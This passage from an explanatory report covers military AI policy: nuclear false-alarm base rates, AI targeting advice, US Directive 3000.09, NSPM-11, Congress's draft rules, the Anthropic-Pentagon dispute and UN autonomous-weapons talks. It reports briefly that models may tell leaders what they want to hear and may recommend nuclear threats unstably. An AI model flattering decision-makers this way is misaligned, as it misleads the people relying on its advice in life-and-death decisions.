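Petrov used knowledge about the world that was not in the satellite data. He later said he had not been certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. Even then, the Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to launch. If launch had been automatic, the reflected sunlight could have triggered it.

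Better software would reduce false alarms, but it could not justify automatic launch, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm once every ten years. Only about one alarm in 29 would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, about one alarm in four would be real. That would greatly help the people who interpret the alarms, but a system that launched on every alarm would still start a nuclear war by mistake about three times out of four.

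The arguments about speed and lost links have some force for nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, leaders may have only minutes to decide, and the first explosions could kill them or cut their communications. But a state with missile submarines at sea can wait before retaliating, because an attack is unlikely to destroy them all. It can also decide in advance who takes over if its leader dies. Nobody can test the claim that machines would make fewer mistakes, because there are no real nuclear attacks to measure them on.

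Tangermann quotes Payne as telling New Scientist that he doesn't think anybody realistically is "turning over the keys to the nuclear silos to machines". A more immediate danger is that people will act on bad advice from AI. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton University, as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. Zhao also says it is uncertain how much major powers use such advice in real decisions.

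Bad advice could do harm well before the president decides. If a model in Petrov's bunker had summarized the satellite reports as "five missiles, high confidence", his superiors might never have learned that the radar showed nothing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that such systems may produce the answers their users want, so a leader inclined to strike could receive a reassuring estimate of the enemy's response.

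The unstable answers that Jensen and colleagues found are another risk. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and three aides in different offices each ask it once, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will get that recommendation. That aide's colleagues may take it for a considered judgement. Jensen and colleagues add that tools which recommend nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal. Asking the question many times and showing the president how the answers vary would expose the instability, but it would not expose a model that gives the same bad advice every time.

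## The rules governments have made and are negotiating

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with software that recommends targets. The law of war applies to both but doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so governments have written more specific rules, which vary greatly in legal force. A Pentagon directive binds the US armed forces, but the Pentagon can change it, whereas it can't change an act of Congress. A contract binds only the supplier and customer who sign it, and a political declaration isn't legally binding.

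### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

US directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff do the first review, before formal development starts. For the second, before the weapon goes to troops, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the weapon, that its testing is adequate and that lawyers have examined it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive everything except the legal review.

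Some weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects and not at people;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit to objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

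The exemption for defending ships covers weapons like the Phalanx gun. It would not cover a system that searches a valley for rocket launchers, even if an officer had 20 seconds to stop each attack, because that system looks for targets instead of defending a base.

The directive doesn't cover advisory software, because its rules depend on what a weapon can do once activated, and a program that only displays a list doesn't fire anything. If the program is connected to a missile but an officer still selects each target, the result is a semi-autonomous weapon, which must meet the directive's design and testing requirements but doesn't need the senior review. That review, by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, would be required for a prototype drone that might select and attack one truck a night, even though a platform that nominates a thousand trucks a day is exempt.

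The Pentagon could reply that a person can stop the platform's mistakes before they harm anyone, and that three officials can't examine every planning tool. That reply is reasonable only if the person catches most of the mistakes. Ordinary product testing, the military's law-of-war policy and a set of AI principles from 2020 still apply to such software, but none of them requires an official as senior as those three to decide whether the platform is good enough to nominate targets.

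Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is or whether it has stopped any bad weapons. DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the latest version of the directive created a working group to support the review. Later that year, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) anything about specific weapons in the process.

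### Doctrine for AI that starts the action

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces decide what to attack, but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg reporters who read it, in a report carried by NDTV, the document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These lines come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they describe a possible direction and do not tell any unit to change what it does today.

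How much would change depends on which actions the AI may start, and "initiates actions" could describe at least two arrangements. In the first, software notices the truck at the farm and sends a second drone to look at it without asking anyone. If the software is wrong, the unit has wasted some battery power. In the second, it also nominates the truck as a target, reserves a howitzer and starts a countdown, so the monitoring officer has to interrupt a process already under way.

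The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The reply describes only current practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine's chapter about the future. But the Pentagon also decides which decisions are critical, and if it stopped counting target nomination as one of them, software could nominate targets unprompted and the statement would still be true.

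### The order to rewrite the directive

The missing guidelines could come in a new version of Directive 3000.09. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue one and ordered a review every year after that.

The Pentagon appears to have missed the deadline. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post article, said that the Pentagon had not released a new one by late September. No report of a release had appeared by early December. An internal draft may well exist, but as far as the public can tell, the 2023 rules are still in force, and nobody outside the government knows how the new ones will differ.

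The memorandum requires the directive to ensure the adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, and it requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a system as controllable if people can watch what it does and what results, and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a working stop button would meet that definition. A system might also meet it if an officer learned in the morning that it had attacked a tractor and switched it off before the next night. The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve attacks, but it doesn't tell the Pentagon to drop the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

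Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers advisory software, because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. It ordered standard testing methods for such systems, and a training curriculum, within 120 days. But it also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance, which included one of the few explicit American rules on targeting advice. That rule barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The replacement policy and a classified annex were due by the same September deadline, so a similar rule may exist without the public knowing.

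Analysts disagree about how far the revision should go. Tan wants only a modest update of the definitions. CSIS proposes counting software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If "selects" includes proposing targets to a person, Maven would need a review, and perhaps another after every major update. Otherwise, the new definition would change little for advisory software.

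On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to make wider use of uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January and begin the command's initial operations by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. Many of the command's drones may have human pilots, since its mission is to field cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. Drones that select their own targets will need the senior review unless an exemption applies or the new directive changes the rules first.

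### What Congress might add

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, and the Pentagon could not change those parts by itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 financial year. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

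The bill is more specific than the directive about what those phrases require. A system would have to let people supervise it, stop it and take manual control, and give them enough data to monitor it. The military would keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would also centrally collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The record-keeping rule may be the most useful of these, because investigators could use the records to find out why a wrong strike happened. The committee's framework covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so the rule might apply to targeting software that the directive leaves out, depending on how the final text defines the systems it covers.

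The bill is no stricter than current policy on human approval, except for decisions to launch nuclear weapons, where it would ban the use of AI. For other weapons, an officer who supervises the weapon and can stop it would satisfy the requirements as the association describes them. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt that part.

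The rules would also need to be enforced, and the committee gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which is supposed to find out how systems perform against an enemy who adapts. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft binds nobody until both houses agree on a text and the president signs it. Public reports since June don't make clear whether the provisions are still in the bill. The provisions began as a Democratic proposal, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text, which gives them a better chance of becoming law than the several rival bills Democrats introduced on their own.

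### The Anthropic dispute

While the government was deciding what limits to set for itself, Anthropic, one of its suppliers, tried to set some by contract. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude, which ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth answered that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to the AP report *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (WTOP News, 2026), Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

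"Any lawful use" can include autonomous weapons, because the law of war doesn't ban them as such and Directive 3000.09 permits them after a review that the Pentagon itself designs. Anthropic's clause would have stayed in force even if the Pentagon rewrote the directive.

Anthropic gave two reasons for refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough, and the company also insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. Better test results could address the first objection but not the second.

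The government holds that troops can't depend on software whose maker may restrict or change it. The June memorandum says that no company should be able to block, disable, or materially modify an AI system the military relies on without the government's approval. Another argument, from democracy, is that voters can remove a government whose weapons policy they dislike but have no such power over a company.

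Dependence on a supplier is most worrying when the supplier can alter or switch off a model during a war, and a contract clause doesn't give it that ability. The Pentagon could also have kept a fixed copy of the model that Anthropic couldn't change, or bought another company's product. Even a fixed copy might refuse a request in the middle of an operation, though, because developers train models to refuse some requests. That risk is a better reason to test a model thoroughly, or to choose a different one, than to treat an American company like a foreign saboteur over terms the Pentagon was free to reject.

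Federal courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) wrote in mid-November, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that the appeals ruling still stood.

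The memorandum makes it risky for other companies to ask for similar limits. It orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though an agency can grant an exception for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Because the order covers only a "pattern of conduct", asking for one clause might not be enough to lose a contract, but few suppliers will want to take that risk. If suppliers stop asking for limits, the only limits on how the US military uses their models will be those in the law and in the government's own policies.

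### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Other governments also say that people must stay in control, but they mean different things by it.

| | Human role | New UN rules | Software that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Opposes a binding treaty | Outside the weapons directive; covered by the June memorandum |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Wants work to continue under the existing weapons convention | Covered by general rules on military AI |
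| NATO | A responsible person, and the ability to switch AI off | Members disagree | Covered by its AI principles |
| China | Human control, but a narrow view of which weapons are unacceptable | Wants terms acceptable to all | Broad political statements |
| Russia | Each state decides how to exercise control | Opposes new restrictions | No special rules |

Britain's phrase, like the American one, doesn't require approval of every attack. It rules out weapons that nobody could use with suitable human involvement, and how much involvement other weapons need depends on the circumstances. Britain's 2024 rules on military AI differ more clearly from Directive 3000.09 because they cover AI across the armed forces, whether or not it is in a weapon. In Britain, a program that ranks targets therefore needs a risk assessment even if it isn't connected to a missile. The strictness of that assessment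 matters more if Britain stops requiring people to choose the targets, as officials have reportedly considered.

In 2021, NATO's members adopted six principles for AI, including "reliability" and "explainability and traceability". The principles apply to advisory software, including the version of Maven that NATO bought, but they are political commitments and not legally binding. The alliance has no common position on a treaty. In November 2026, for example, Belgium joined a proposal to negotiate binding rules, and the United States opposed it.

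China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but its definition covers very few of them. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human involvement throughout, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects and be able to evolve by learning. The valley-searching system would fall outside this definition if it had a stop button. China could therefore support such a ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces want.

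Russia opposes new restrictions more openly. At a meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that existing law fully applies and that he saw no convincing argument for adding to it, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) calls this position a minimalist vision of human oversight. If each state chooses its own methods of control, a state that gave its officers two seconds to stop an attack could say it had complied.

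### The September text

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years on a common text. On 4 September, the last day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian objections might prevent an agreement. The group adopted a weakened text that night.

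The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes the weapons that future rules would cover. It treats a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology as a single weapon system if, together, they can find, choose and attack a target with nobody intervening. Under this wording, a state couldn't avoid the rules by putting the targeting software and the missile in separate units. The rules still wouldn't cover the combination if an officer really approves each target.

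On the last day, the chair said that the final version of the UN text classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic UN transcript. The US directive classes many homing missiles as semi-autonomous because of what people intend them to attack, so some missiles could fall into different categories under the two texts. The UN text makes an exception for a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have picked out. A general category, such as "rocket launchers in this valley", doesn't qualify, and the two texts agree on that point.

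The text also says that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed those parts but listed what states had cut on the insistence of a few governments, including Russia and the United States:

- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
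- international law other than the law of war, such as human rights law.

Reliability and traceability are also among the NATO principles that the United States endorsed in 2021. The United States may still intend to follow them and object only to including them in a text that could become a treaty.

According to IANS's summary of a Washington Post report, the draft also would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, but the American and Russian delegations had that provision removed. They spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and the observers had left. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's delegate partly supported the account. The delegate told the later meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but did not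 name them. The deletions that Human Rights Watch listed therefore have better support than the removal of the review requirement, which rests on one newspaper's reporting.

Under that requirement, states could have used autonomous weapons only against targets that people had reviewed in advance, because a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can't wait for someone to check each one. This may be why two governments that are developing such weapons objected. Neither the US State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions. With the provision deleted, states must still do everything feasible to verify a target, but each state decides whether that includes a check by a person.

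Even the remaining text may oblige states to do little. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that "must" in the text referred only to obligations a state already had, and that human control did not mean constant direct control at every stage.

### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference, held in Geneva in November, would start formal negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, published by Khaama Press, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

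Early on 21 November the conference settled for giving the experts two more years to develop an "instrument", after which they will recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegations chose "develop" because some refused to accept "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

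Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the mandate a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The states have agreed to produce an instrument for the first time in more than ten years of discussion. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the states that opposed a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

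The ICRC (2026) proposes that a treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. A rocket launcher is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a military target only if fighters use it. Under this rule, a weapon that recognised objects by their appearance could attack the launcher but not the house, so it wouldn't have to judge whether fighters were using a building, which is the kind of judgement software is worst at. Armed forces could also test whether a weapon follows the rule, but the rule wouldn't protect people standing beside the launcher.

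Treaty supporters could also leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as others did over landmines. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is many more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules soon, perhaps because an "instrument" can be voluntary. A separate treaty could be stricter and come sooner, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

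### Where decision support would fit

The text that states agreed in September covers weapons, but not a program that proposes 1,000 targets to officers who approve nearly all of them. In their report for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for such software: include it in the weapons talks, start a separate process, or do neither.

Including AI decision support in the weapons talks would let the same experts consider closely related problems together. But those experts needed three years to agree on how to describe a weapon, and militaries also use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies and draft briefings. Adding all these uses would give every reluctant government new reasons to object. A narrower addition is more realistic, such as a rule for software that sends its recommendations directly to a weapon.

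A separate process could deal with problems that a weapons treaty would probably miss, such as old data and poorly trained reviewers. Such a process is in its early stages. In June 2026 the UN held informal discussions in Geneva on military AI in general, for which Human Rights Watch prepared recommendations. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, asks the more than 50 states that have endorsed it to train users of such systems to resist automation bias. That addresses decision support more directly than anything in Directive 3000.09, but the declaration isn't binding.

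Support for voluntary commitments may be shrinking, however. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in 2023. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the second summit's declaration in 2024, but China, which had endorsed the first, did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit signed its agreement. The drop may be partly because that agreement was more practical, and governments find it easier to sign general principles than steps they would have to carry out.

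Doing neither would leave decision support governed only by the existing law of war and each state's own policies. The law already applies to every attack, and a government can update its own rules far faster than 128 states can agree on new ones. But a government can also withdraw its rules just as fast, as the United States did with its 2024 rule on casualty estimates, or keep them from the public, as it has with its targeting doctrine.

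Any international rule on AI advice would be hard to verify because inspectors can't see from outside how carefully an officer reviewed a target. States would have to keep records of each review and let outsiders examine at least a sample. Armed forces will resist that during a war because the records would reveal how they find their targets. They might accept an inspection after the fighting, or let outside observers test their reviewers with false target recommendations in an exercise.
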